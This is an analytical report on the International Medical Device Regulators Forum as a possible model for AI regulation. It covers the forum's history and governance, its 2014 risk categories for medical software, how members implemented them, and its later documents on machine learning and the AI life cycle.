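# The International Medical Device Regulators Forum as a model for AI regulation

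## From the Global Harmonization Task Force to the forum, 1992 to 2012

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, or "the forum") is a voluntary group of regulators that writes shared technical documents on how to regulate medical devices, from hip implants to diagnostic software. People concerned with AI cite it because some of its documents deal with medical software that uses AI, and because its way of working looks like a model for bringing national AI laws closer together. The forum could help with medical software without suiting AI in general, so these two reasons need separate evidence. Device regulation more broadly has also served as a precedent. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that private regulators, supervised by government, oversee AI companies, and they counted the private certification of device quality among their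 more hopeful examples.

### One product, many regulators

A company that makes an infusion pump and wants to sell it in Brazil, Canada and Japan must deal with three authorities. Each has its own law and may require its own application file, factory inspection and accident report form, so the company repeats much of the work. In *Regulatory Harmonization*, Grant Ramaley (2026), who works at the manufacturer Aseptico, ranks device rules among the strongest technical barriers to trade and argues that small and medium-size companies cannot meet dozens of different demands. The problem affects regulators too, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Ramaley, has only limited capacity to inspect manufacturers around the world.

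Harmonization means making the rules of different countries the same. The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), the forum's predecessor, tried this in April 2012 when it approved a single definition of "medical device" for any country to write into its law. Convergence is looser. National requirements become more similar over time through shared concepts and practices, while the laws stay separate. For example, the forum has published a framework for "unique device identification", a system of codes that lets a regulator trace a faulty device to its origin, and each country that wants such a system builds its own based on the framework. Reliance means that one regulator gives weight to another's assessment but stays responsible for its own decision. Their rules can remain different. Similarly, several authorities use the report of a single factory audit under the Medical Device Single Audit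 Program.

Official documents distinguish harmonization from convergence less clearly. In its terms of reference, IMDRF (2024) uses "harmonization" to mean the adoption of identical documents and standards, and treats it as one of the means to convergence. In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, IMDRF (2025) makes convergence the mission and then lists five areas in which to "advance global harmonization". The GHTF began with the stricter aim of harmonization.

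### Twenty years of the task force

In September 1992, senior regulators and industry representatives from the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan met in Nice to consider a partnership. The group held its first formal meeting in January 1993, and Australia joined that November, according to IMDRF's *GHTF History*. These five became the founding members. They wanted "greater uniformity" between national systems to support both patient safety and access to new devices (IMDRF, *GHTF Archives*). Companies belonged to the GHTF as partners. Trade associations sat on its steering committee beside the regulators, and when a regulator was chair, the vice-chair came from industry, according to Nancy Shadeed's presentation for the forum's fifth anniversary (Shadeed (2016), in *5 Years of IMDRF*).

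Study groups did the technical work. There were eventually five, covering assessment before sale, surveillance after sale, quality systems, auditing and clinical evidence. By February 1998 several drafts were ready, including one on the essential principles of safety and performance, but the GHTF could not distribute them further because it had no procedure for consultation or approval. It adopted procedures in September 2000, and a steering committee first met in 2001. The GHTF produced more than 50 guidance and other documents, along with a "regulatory model" that tied the guidance together across the life of a device.

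Opinions differ on how widely countries adopted the GHTF's guidance. Gaffney (2012), in *GHTF Says Final Goodbyes, Shutters Website*, called the GHTF arguably the most successful attempt to harmonize device standards anywhere, and noted that countries outside it frequently adopted its guidance. A month earlier, people from industry had named a lack of adoption in developing countries as one of the GHTF's limitations, according to Gaffney (2012) in *Regulators, Industry Discuss Potential Impact of IMDRF*.

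The founders' own conduct did more to end the task force. Their regulators met in Washington in February 2011. In its chair's statement the following month, GHTF (2011) called the regulatory model substantially complete and the founders' systems largely aligned with it. But the founders had not fully achieved uniform implementation "at an operational level", and the membership no longer reflected the world market. According to FDAnews' *Survey Blames Founding Members for GHTF’s Limited Impact*, industry and regulatory groups attributed the task force's limited impact to a perception that the five founders were slow to adopt its guidance.

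The regulators responded by forming a new group that they alone would run. Shadeed writes that they did so because they needed a setting in which to exchange confidential information, because they had final responsibility for public health, and because manufacturing had spread to emerging economies that the GHTF had left out. According to *IMDRF Asks for Industry Input on Device Harmonization*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the regulators also wanted to work faster, with industry's input but without long negotiations over wording. Ramaley writes that the FDA took the lead, and that it wanted to keep industry out of formal decisions and set up a shared audit programme to make up for its own shortage of inspections.

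At a steering committee meeting in May 2011, company representatives raised concerns about their future input (GHTF, 2011). Gaffney reports that Shamiram Feinglass, a vice president at the device maker Zimmer, accepted at a conference in October 2012 that working behind closed doors could get things done quickly, but added, "At some point, the door needs to be open."

The main complaint was that governments were slow to adopt the guidance, and taking away industry's vote did not address it. Two other changes came closer. The forum made implementation a formal stage in the life of each document. It also chose a few well-defined topics, which Medtech Insight's *With Transition To IMDRF, Focus Shifts To Convergence On Discrete Regulatory Practices* describes as practical matters that would not need new national legislation. The first five projects included device codes, the single audit and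 a common format for applications. But at the October 2012 conference, Jacqueline Minor of the European Commission warned that regulators could end up with the "lowest common denominator" unless governments changed their laws where necessary.

The GHTF's members decided to disband it in 2011, but it did not dissolve until the end of 2012. Accounts of when it ended differ, mostly because it overlapped with the forum for about a year. The Gray Sheet's *Global Harmonization Task Force To Disband As Focus Shifts To Implementation* (2011) reported the plan to disband in March 2011, and some later writers have taken 2011 as the date. Regulators founded the forum in Ottawa on 6 and 7 October 2011 (IMDRF (2011)), and its first full meeting, in Singapore, ended on 1 March 2012 (Gaffney (2012), in *IMDRF Concludes Inaugural Meeting, Looks to Assume GHTF Duties*). In the minutes of its April 2012 meeting,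 GHTF (2012) explained that unfinished drafts could not pass to the forum because the participants differed, and urged the study groups to finish by October. The GHTF held its last conference in Tokyo that autumn, and its chair, Asanuma (2012), said farewell to it in November in *GHTF Closing Statement*. The forum's history page dates the end of the GHTF's final period to December 2012.

### Who decides, and how

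The Management Committee makes the forum's decisions. Its twelve members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Switzerland joined most recently, in March 2025 (MedTech Europe's *News from Japan* (2025)). China attended the founding meeting in Ottawa but remained an observer until it joined the core membership in March 2013 (Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Forum Adds To Ambitious Policy Agenda*). The terms of reference give every delegation an equal voice, including those of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia.

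The committee decides by consensus and does not vote on its documents. In exceptional cases, a member may opt out of an implementation project or of drafting a technical document, for example because its existing law is an obstacle. The standard operating procedures (IMDRF, 2025) set stricter rules for membership. Existing full members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, so any of them can block an applicant. For observers and affiliates, the committee aims for unanimity but can accept 75 percent agreement.

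The chair and the secretariat rotate together every year, and Singapore holds them in 2026. The country in the chair hosts two meetings in person and two by teleconference, and participants pay their own travel. Around the committee stand several groups with smaller rights:

| Group | Part in decisions | Closed sessions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management Committee members | Yes | Yes | Join two-thirds of working groups; take a turn as chair |
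| Official observers (regulators and the World Health Organization) | No | Yes | Join at least half of working groups |
| Affiliate members (regulators) | No | By invitation | Report yearly on their use of forum documents |
| Regional harmonization initiatives | No | By invitation | Gather members' comments; give training on forum documents |
| Industry Group | No | No | Advise the committee; pass drafts to companies for comment |

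Industry therefore lost its vote but kept a good deal of access. Most technical working groups are open to company representatives. Companies may nominate up to two, and the group's chair accepts or rejects them based on their expertise. Closed groups, which handle confidential information or regulators' internal practices, normally admit only committee members and official observers. The Industry Group, formally established in March 2025, may also propose new projects, and the committee must give it written reasons if it refuses.

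### Seven stages, the last of them optional

Every technical document follows the same route:

1. Assignment. A member of any kind, or the Industry Group, proposes a project. If the committee approves it, a working group should finish within 18 to 24 months.
2. Development. The working group writes a draft and circulates it to experts, but not to the public.
3. Advancement to a proposed document. The committee checks the draft against the agreed scope and the forum's procedures. It may send the draft back or stop it.
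4. Consultation. The forum posts the text on its website for comment, generally for no more than three months.
5. Advancement to a final document. The working group resolves the comments, the committee endorses the text and the chair signs it.
6. Publication on the forum's website.
7. Implementation by regulators in their own jurisdictions.

Under the procedures, implementation is "at the discretion of each regulatory authority", and a regulator may need a year or more to implement a document. A document counts as implemented if the regulator follows all its relevant elements, and as partly implemented if the regulator leaves some out or applies the document to a smaller range of products. A regulator may also class a document as not implemented or not applicable.

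The committee can suspend a member, by a 75 percent majority, for failing in its duties or seriously harming the forum's work or reputation. A full member's listed duties cover attendance, working groups and the chair, but not writing any particular document into national rules. Affiliates, by contrast, must show that they have implemented forum documents or have a detailed plan to do so, and then report on progress every year, although they have no part in approving the texts. The forum defined implementation, the step at which the GHTF had stumbled, and set a scale for it, but gave itself no way to compel its most powerful members to implement its documents.

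### A narrow table

Ramaley argues that the FDA has kept full membership limited to hold the forum to its own priorities. Whatever the motive, the entry rules favour large and well-funded agencies. An applicant must have regional influence, three consecutive years as an official observer, a record of work in at least half of the working groups, and enough staff and money to run the forum for a year. Observer status requires two earlier years of participation, so the ordinary route takes at least five years. In exceptional circumstances an applicant can use an expedited procedure, but it still needs regional influence and the capacity to chair.

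Most of Asia had no seat in the GHTF, and regulators and industry specialists from the Asia-Pacific region had formed an alternative long before in response. This was the Asian Harmonization Working Party, now the Global Harmonization Working Party (GHWP). It paid more attention to what small agencies could manage, and it grew. By Ramaley's count, it includes regulators from more than three times as many economies as sit on the forum's Management Committee. It also kept industry in its leadership. The minutes of its December 2025 meeting list one vice-chair from a regulator and another from industry (GHWP, 2025). Ramaley does not present it as a model of good government, though, and describes three years of leadership trouble, little use of formal votes, and China largely defining which guidance counts as mutually beneficial.

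The Asian working party, now the GHWP, was an affiliate organization of the early forum, and many of its members attend the forum today as affiliates or observers.

Keeping a committee small may make documents easier to draft without doing much for their implementation. Under a consensus rule, each new full member can hold up a text, and the text must fit a wider range of legal systems and budgets. Ramaley's own example, whether a regulator in Pakistan could evaluate a complex AI-driven device, suggests how much needs might differ within a larger committee. But the GHTF had only five founding members, and they agreed on dozens of documents that they still did not apply uniformly.

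So far the forum has widened participation without changing who makes decisions. It introduced affiliate membership in 2023, and its total membership rose from 17 to 47 over the course of its 2021 to 2025 strategic plan. Taiwan's regulator is an affiliate. In *參與 2025 年第 28 屆國際醫療器材主管機關論壇 (IMDRF) 年會系列會議*, two of its officials, 錢 and 林 (2025), describe attending the September 2025 meetings in Sapporo in that capacity. Under the strategic plan, a governance subcommittee is to review the membership criteria and propose a new structure by 2030, subject to the Management Committee's endorsement.

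## How the 2014 framework sorts medical software by risk

The forum's work on medical software began with a gap in older device law. Regulators had sorted devices by how far they enter the body, how long they stay there, how close they come to sensitive organs, and whether they deliver energy or a substance. A program that reads a brain scan and reports a stroke does none of these things, but its errors can cause harm because a doctor who relies on it may give the wrong treatment or none.

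IMDRF (2014) noted in *Software as a Medical Device* that existing rules dealt mostly with software built into dedicated hardware, while more and more medical programs ran on ordinary phones, computers and cloud servers. Such programs can behave differently on different machines. Users may not install updates, and copies can spread beyond the manufacturer's control.

### What counts as software as a medical device

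IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) replaced the term "standalone software" with "software as a medical device" (SaMD). The new term covers software "intended to be used for one or more medical purposes" that achieves them "without being part of a hardware medical device". Medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease.

Software falls outside the definition if a hardware device needs it to perform the device's medical function. The code that drives an infusion pump is therefore not SaMD, even if a company sells it separately. Physical location doesn't matter, so a program that helps detect breast cancer is SaMD even when it runs on a general-purpose computer inside the imaging machine. The definition also leaves out software with no medical purpose of its own, such as a program that schedules appointments, encrypts data from a device or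 warns that an X-ray tube is wearing out.

Whether software has a medical purpose depends on its intended use, which the forum defines as the "objective intent" of the manufacturer, as shown in the specifications, instructions and other information the manufacturer provides. The forum added that this information may include sales and marketing material. So a company whose advertisements promise a diagnosis can't safely rely on a disclaimer in the manual.

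### From a statement to a category

The 2014 risk framework turns the intended use into one of four categories:

1. The manufacturer writes a "definition statement" that sets out what the software is for. The statement also describes the core functions, which don't affect the category but help the manufacturer judge later changes.
2. The statement specifies what the output does. Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on its output at once or soon. It *drives clinical management* if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency or picking up early signs of disease. It *informs clinical management* if it sets out options or gathers information without prompting any action soon.
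3. The statement specifies the patient's situation. In a *critical* situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration, or the patients are especially fragile. A *serious* condition progresses moderately, is often curable and normally leaves time to notice a mistake, though an error could still lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A *non-serious* condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.
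4. The manufacturer looks up the category in a table, where IV means the highest impact on health and I the lowest.

| What the output does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Software that tells doctors which kind of stroke a patient is having, so they can choose a treatment, is in category IV. Software that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later is in category I.

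If the manufacturer names several situations, the product takes the highest category that any of them would give. If a change to the software alters the definition statement, the manufacturer must categorize it again. When lay users use software in a serious situation without a specialist's support, the framework treats the situation as critical, presumably because lay users are less likely to spot a wrong answer. Software keeps its own category when it is a module of a larger system.

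The forum revised the scheme a good deal before publication. Patel (2014), the chair of the working group, reported in the presentation *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* that a two-month consultation drew more than 700 comments. Category I was the most dangerous in the draft, and the group reversed the numbering. Patel's slides also applied the highest-category rule to software whose outputs vary in significance, so a program that both informs and diagnoses would count as diagnosing. The final wording of the rule mentions only multiple situations or conditions.

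### One program, three categories

One example is software that analyses a picture of a mole, measuring how irregular the mole and the surrounding skin are and mapping the pattern of growth. Skin cancer can kill, so the situation is critical.

The software is in category IV if the manufacturer states that it determines whether the mole is malignant, because it then diagnoses. It is in category III if the manufacturer states that its pictures and measurements supplement the other information a clinician uses to reach a diagnosis, because it then drives clinical management. IMDRF gives an example of each. Its table also implies that the software would be in category II if it only informed a clinician of the options for diagnosing or treating such a mole and did not prompt any action soon.

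The code could be identical in all three products. The forum accepted this consequence, and its later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) describes otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as "distinct devices".

This makes sense because a wrong answer does more damage if nobody checks it, and a clinician who has examined the patient may well catch the software's mistake. But a manufacturer can also lower the category by claiming less for its software. A busy clinic might treat the "supplementary" reading as the diagnosis, and the category would stay at III. IMDRF warned that users can come to rely too heavily on software as they get used to it, but it left manufacturers to manage that risk and did not let it affect the category.

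### What the category leaves out

The forum listed sixteen aspects of software and its setting that can affect patient safety, including ease of use, the strength of the clinical evidence, and whether users can see how the software reaches its results. It then kept only those that a statement of intended use can reveal and grouped them into the two factors in the table. Transparency and the type of technology don't affect the category, so a simple formula and a neural network with the same stated use fall in the same cell.

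This choice suits AI because the scheme doesn't go out of date whenever engineers find a new technique. Its drawback is that it doesn't account for how much harder it may be for a clinician to catch an error in a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. The 2025 document lists autonomy and explainability among the features that manufacturers should consider describing, but it supplements the 2014 table rather than replacing it.

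The categories also leave out the probability of error. Risk management usually combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, but the category reflects only how much depends on an accurate answer. A program that is wrong once in a thousand cases can therefore share a category with one that is wrong once in five.

The forum addressed reliability in two follow-up documents. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2015) explains how to apply existing quality management practice to software, scaled to the type of SaMD. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) calls for evidence that the output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes data correctly, and that its results achieve the intended purpose in the target patients. It treats independent review of that evidence as more important for categories III and IV. It also suggests that a manufacturer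 without enough evidence for the intended use could change that use to one its evidence supports.

The framework also has no legal force. IMDRF wrote that it "is not a regulatory classification" and does not imply that countries' classification rules are converging. An appendix compares the categories to the protection classes for lasers, which also label a level of impact without specifying how regulators must respond. According to Patel, the draft went further and included a section on "Recommended Controls & Oversight", which became a section of "considerations" after the consultation.

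The forum's members agreed on common terms and categories but left it to national law to decide what each category requires. A manufacturer can therefore work out that its product is in category III without learning whether any country requires approval before sale, or what tests that country would require. International convergence often works this way, but agreement on the categories is weak evidence of agreement on regulation.

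### Strain in the forum's own examples

Even the framework's terms are open to dispute. The 2014 document places sound therapy software for tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, in category III because it treats a serious condition. But the same example describes tinnitus as a condition "for which minor therapeutic intervention is useful", and the forum lists needing only minor intervention as one sign of a non-serious condition. If tinnitus were classed as non-serious, the software would fall into category II.

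The rule on lay users causes similar problems. For example, the forum puts software that helps diabetic patients calculate their insulin dose before a meal in category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious situation. If patients use it without a specialist's support, the situation should count as critical and the software should be in category III, but the forum doesn't specify whether they have that support. Another program uses a phone's microphone to detect interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. The forum puts it in category III, and the same rule could raise it to IV.

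I find a third case harder to defend than either of these.

The forum places in category I software that collects data from wearable sensors on elderly patients with several chronic conditions and alerts caregivers to a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection. It classifies this software as only informing clinical management in a serious situation. Yet the forum's own definitions count detecting early signs of disease as driving clinical management, and treat fragile patients as a sign of a critical situation. On that reading, the software belongs in category III.

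These are only illustrations, and most of the others fit the table well. But even regulators who worked on the text together could arrive at debatable categories, so regulators and companies who apply it separately will probably disagree more often.

### A chatbot with no stated medical use

General-purpose language models pose a deeper problem because the method starts from a statement that their developers may never write. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators developed their current approaches for AI built to produce specific healthcare decisions. People often use language models for tasks that nobody designed them for.

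Suppose someone sends a general chatbot a photograph of a mole, and it replies that the mole is malignant. For that person, it has done the same job as the category IV skin software. But if the developer has stated no medical purpose, in its marketing or anywhere else, the chatbot isn't SaMD and gets no category.

If the developer instead declared every medical use the model could serve, the highest-category rule would put the whole product in Category IV, including its advice on mild headaches. The developer would then need evidence for an almost endless list of uses. The framework has no good way to place a product between these extremes unless the developer narrows the product's intended use.

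Narrower products can also be hard to classify. Ong and colleagues judge that software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes would not be a medical device in the United States, would probably be one in the United Kingdom, and might be one in the European Union. They argue that writing such a summary involves interpreting clinical data, which may influence later decisions. They also cite the forum as an example of the international effort that language models need, although its main tool for software depends on a specific intended use, which these models lack.

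OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The new ChatGPT Health service lets users connect their medical records and helps them understand recent test results, but OpenAI states that the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that its intended use does include diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should act against it as an unregulated medical device.

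The forum's definition partly supports Martin because it refers to objective intent and allows marketing as evidence. OpenAI can reply that explaining a test result or preparing someone for an appointment does not amount to diagnosis. The main question is how much weight a regulator gives to a disclaimer when the product's behaviour contradicts it.

Participants in a February 2026 workshop run by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, gave disclaimers little weight. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not state agency policy, reports that they believed a product's status as a medical device should depend on its actual function and risks. They thought a model that outputs "You have this disease" would probably qualify, but not one that outputs "You may have this disease".

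A test based on function would cover products that avoid regulation through disclaimers, but it could also classify almost any capable chatbot as a medical device, since people can ask it about their symptoms. The participants also saw a risk that patients would turn to general models if regulated products refused to answer questions outside their approved use.

A manufacturer could write a definition statement without much difficulty even for a product that uses a language model, if the product's use is narrow. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes one example, a diabetes app from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model talks with the patient, while a fixed algorithm works out insulin adjustments under a plan that the patient's doctor has set.

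The FDA (2026) has since begun to reconsider how to assess the risk of generative AI in medical devices, and issued a discussion paper in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The measure of consequence is close to the forum's scale of situations. The measure of independence gives more weight to what a system does without human help, whereas the 2014 table uses the purpose of the output.

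The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the two axes but doesn't want the FDA to apply them to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Under that approach, the table still wouldn't cover a chatbot whose developer successfully disclaims any medical purpose.

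## What regulators did with the framework, and the move to machine learning, 2015 to 2026

The forum publishes a report on how far its members have implemented each technical document. The 1 September 2026 edition lists seven of the twelve full members as having implemented the 2014 risk framework: Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, Russia, Singapore and Switzerland (IMDRF, 2026). The other five, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, report that they have partly implemented it.

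Members grade themselves, using the definitions in the forum's procedures. The forum doesn't publish reasons for the grades or name the national rules behind them, so outsiders can't easily check the grades.

The American grade is the most surprising. An FDA official, Bakul Patel, chaired the group that wrote the framework, and a year earlier IMDRF (2025) listed the United States under "implemented". No other full member's grade for this document changed between the two editions. The FDA may have changed its practice or just graded itself more strictly. The lower grade fits better with how American law classifies software.

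### The same software in Europe and the United States

The EU sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in a person's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Before anything above class I is sold, a "notified body" must be involved. This is an independent organization that a government has authorized to assess devices.

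The EU guidance MDCG 2019-11, last revised on 17 June 2025 according to Esser (2025), explains how to apply the rule. The original 2019 edition included a table that translates the forum's categories into EU classes. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes class IIb, and categories I and II both become class IIa. Although this removes the distinction between the two lowest categories, the EU can fairly report the framework as implemented because the forum left classification to national law.

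The skin-lesion software shows a second difference, which concerns programs that only help with a diagnosis. A program that declares a mole malignant falls in category IV and therefore class III. One whose measurements supplement a clinician's judgement falls in category III, which the guidance table matches to class IIb. But Rule 11 itself classifies software by the harm a decision could cause, and a doctor who wrongly leaves a melanoma in place may cause a death whether the software made the diagnosis or only helped with it. Read literally, the rule could put both programs in class III.

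The FDA doesn't use the forum's table to assign devices to its three classes. A manufacturer usually looks for a device type already on the market with the same intended use, and if one exists, the new product normally joins its class. Otherwise, the product starts in class III, the most demanding, unless the FDA agrees that the risk is low enough to create a new type in class I or II.

Precedent therefore matters a lot. In 2011 the FDA approved MelaFind, which used images of moles to help dermatologists decide whether to take a biopsy, as a class III device. In January 2024 it put DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists assess suspicious lesions, in class II. Both include their own hardware, so neither is SaMD, but they closely resemble the program that supplements a clinician's judgement. It would be harder to find a precedent for a program that diagnosed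 skin cancer by itself.

The forum's examples of category I, at the other end of the scale, include a program that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later. Since 2016, American law has excluded software that only stores or displays such data from the definition of a device. The EU guidance also excludes software that only stores, archives or transmits data, so the program probably isn't a medical device in either place. If it analysed the readings to guide treatment, it would generally be in class IIa or higher in the EU.

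A company therefore can't tell from a column of members reporting "implemented" whether its product will get the same class, or any class, in two markets. That would require comparing how both markets classify the same devices, one by one.

### Europe's plan to change its rule

The EU is now revising Rule 11. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would amend the device regulation. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, expects some software to move to a lower class, so its manufacturers would no longer need an assessment by a notified body.

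Lawyers disagree about how much software would benefit. Gleiss Lutz reads the new wording as making class I the general rule for medical software, a fundamental change from a system in which almost none qualifies. Bristows calls the classification changes underwhelming and thinks the new rule confirms that almost no class I software exists. Both readings could be accurate if class I is the starting point and the exceptions cover most products.

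*Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from the European trade association COCIR, argues that three terms in the proposal, "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", are too open to interpretation, which is a likely source of the trouble. The first two are the forum's terms from 2014, and the distinction between them also caused the problem with the forum's example of sensors on elderly patients. If the proposal passes as written, EU law will move closer to the forum's vocabulary and take on this ambiguity, with much more at stake for manufacturers.

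The reform was not yet law in early December 2026, so the existing Rule 11 still applied. The European Parliament's public health committee had kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments also had to agree.

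### Terms and principles for machine learning

The forum's first document on machine learning, published in 2022, defined terms. A "machine learning-enabled medical device" is one that uses machine learning, in part or in whole, to achieve its intended medical purpose. The entry for "validation" may be the most useful. Engineers often use the word for a step in tuning a model, while device regulators use it for objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A company that tells a regulator it has "validated" its model could therefore mean something much weaker than the regulator assumes. The forum recommended avoiding the engineers' sense when discussing medical devices.

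Shared terms last only as long as members keep using them. The FDA announced in November 2026 that it would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its official documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. The forum's definitions remain usable because they are mostly about machine learning, but its newer documents use "artificial intelligence" throughout their titles and texts.

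Good machine learning practice (GMLP) came next. It consists of ten principles for manufacturers, which in short are:

1. Understand the intended use, and involve several kinds of expertise throughout the product's life.
2. Follow good practice in software engineering, design and security.
3. Use data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep the data for testing independent of the data for training.
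5. Judge the model against a reference standard that is fit for the purpose.
6. Suit the model to the available data and the intended use.
7. Assess how people and the AI perform together.
8. Test the device under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear and essential information.
10. Monitor the model in use, and manage the risks of retraining it.

Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in October 2021. The forum published its own version for consultation on 1 July 2024. The substance is the same, but the forum put the intended use at the head of the first principle, where the 2021 text had only the mix of expertise. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, therefore slightly overstated the match by describing the two sets as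 identical. The forum made its text final in January 2025.

The principles leave a lot unspecified. Two regulators could both require representative data and still disagree about how many patients a company must test, or which countries those patients must come from.

### How members grade themselves on the newer documents

The table counts the twelve full members' grades in September 2026. It includes the forum's 2026 playbook on reliance, for regulators that want to use each other's assessments.

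| Document | Implemented | Partly | Not implemented or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaMD definitions (2013) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Risk framework (2014) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Machine learning terms (2022) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| GMLP (2025) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Software-specific risk (2025) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Reliance playbook (2026) | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Australia reports that it has partly implemented GMLP, and Brazil and Russia report that they have not implemented it. "Not implemented" also covers a process that has started but isn't complete, so those two countries may have begun work.

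By September 2025, about eight months after GMLP became final, seven members had reported implementing it. The forum expects that a regulator may need a year or more, but three of the seven had already issued nearly the same principles in 2021. It is also easier to claim to follow a general principle than to rewrite a classification rule, which may be why GMLP already has more "implemented" grades than the 2014 framework.

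The playbook has the fewest implementations, and its subject requires more of regulators. The United Kingdom and Switzerland are the two members that have not implemented it, although the UK's MHRA plans to open reliance routes in 2027 for devices that the FDA and other trusted regulators have approved.

### What the 2025 risk document adds

The 2014 framework covers only SaMD. The forum's 2025 document on software-specific risk covers all medical device software, including the code inside a pump or a scanner. It helps manufacturers describe a product under four headings, in enough detail for someone else to judge the risk. The headings are the medical problem, the context of use, the software's function, and how the software changes.

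IMDRF also distinguishes software by its autonomy, which has no separate place in the 2014 table. The four groups are software whose output a user considers before deciding, software that acts while a user supervises, software that acts alone in some cases, and software that acts alone in all cases. A skin program that dismissed harmless-looking moles by itself and sent only the suspicious ones to a doctor would belong to the third group, and nobody would check the dismissed moles for mistakes.

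The heading on change is also new. Under it, manufacturers should state whether the software retrains itself or the manufacturer or user controls updates, and whether a change affects one patient, one clinic or a whole country.

The 2014 categories leave out the probability of error, and IMDRF found no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. The document therefore suggests assuming that the software does fail, by setting that probability to 1, and then using the other circumstances to work out how likely harm is. This is cautious, and it directs attention to whether anyone would notice a failure in time. But manufacturers get no credit at this stage for software that rarely fails.

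None of this changes the old categories. The forum wanted to show how a regulator might categorize software "without prescribing a single 'correct' and universal category", and it repeated that the document does not imply that national rules will converge. Eleven years after the first framework, members agreed on more questions to ask about software, but not on how the answers should affect its class.

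### The draft on the AI life cycle

In March 2026 the Management Committee, meeting in Singapore, agreed to publish a more practical draft, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), dated 7 April, follows a device through eight steps:

1. Planning and design, including whether the product needs AI at all or whether fixed rules would do.
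2. Data collection and management.
3. Model building and tuning.
4. Verification and validation, first of the model on data from outside its training environment and then of the whole device, with its intended users.
5. Deployment.
6. Operations and monitoring.
7. Evaluation of performance in real use.
8. Sunsetting, or taking the device out of use.

Quality management, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity apply at every step. The steps form a loop, and a manufacturer can skip some of them. If a device starts to perform badly, for instance, the manufacturer might return to planning and then go straight to validation, because new labelling could solve the problem without a new model.

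The draft is much more detailed than GMLP. For example, it recommends that manufacturers record how they generated synthetic data, justify its use and label it so that they can trace it later. It also warns that the risks of over-reliance on AI may develop slowly and go undetected in early testing.

The draft also has advice for companies that build a device on another company's large language model. They should look into the supplier's reliability, the model's version history and its tendency to invent facts, and should expect that its training data won't represent their patients. The supplier may also change the model later and make the device worse. This advice is sensible, but it is all for the device manufacturer, which may have little influence over a large AI company. The draft is not for developers of general chatbots with no claimed medical purpose. IMDRF also notes that the draft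 is not comprehensive for generative AI or for models that keep learning.

The consultation closed on 10 June. The September implementation report doesn't list the draft, but it also omits a document on change control that the forum finalized in August, so the omission alone doesn't show the draft's status.

### Leading or ratifying

The forum's GMLP text mostly ratified principles that three of its members had agreed in 2021. The final version came more than three years later, and ChatGPT was released in the meantime. In June 2024, weeks before the forum's consultation began, the same three regulators issued further principles on transparency, asking manufacturers to consider how much detail each audience needs and to design information around the people who use it. Al-Faruque noted that the forum's text did not include the transparency principles.

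The August document, on predetermined change control plans, followed a similar course. In these plans, a manufacturer and a regulator agree in advance on changes the manufacturer may later make to its software. According to RAPS, the FDA adopted the plans first and the forum took up the idea afterwards. The European Commission wrote it into its proposed reform. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the final document gives regulators principles for writing their own rules on them.

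The forum did better in its earlier work. It wrote the SaMD definition and risk categories itself, before the EU adopted Rule 11 in 2017, and it published its machine learning terms only about seven months after the three regulators published their principles.

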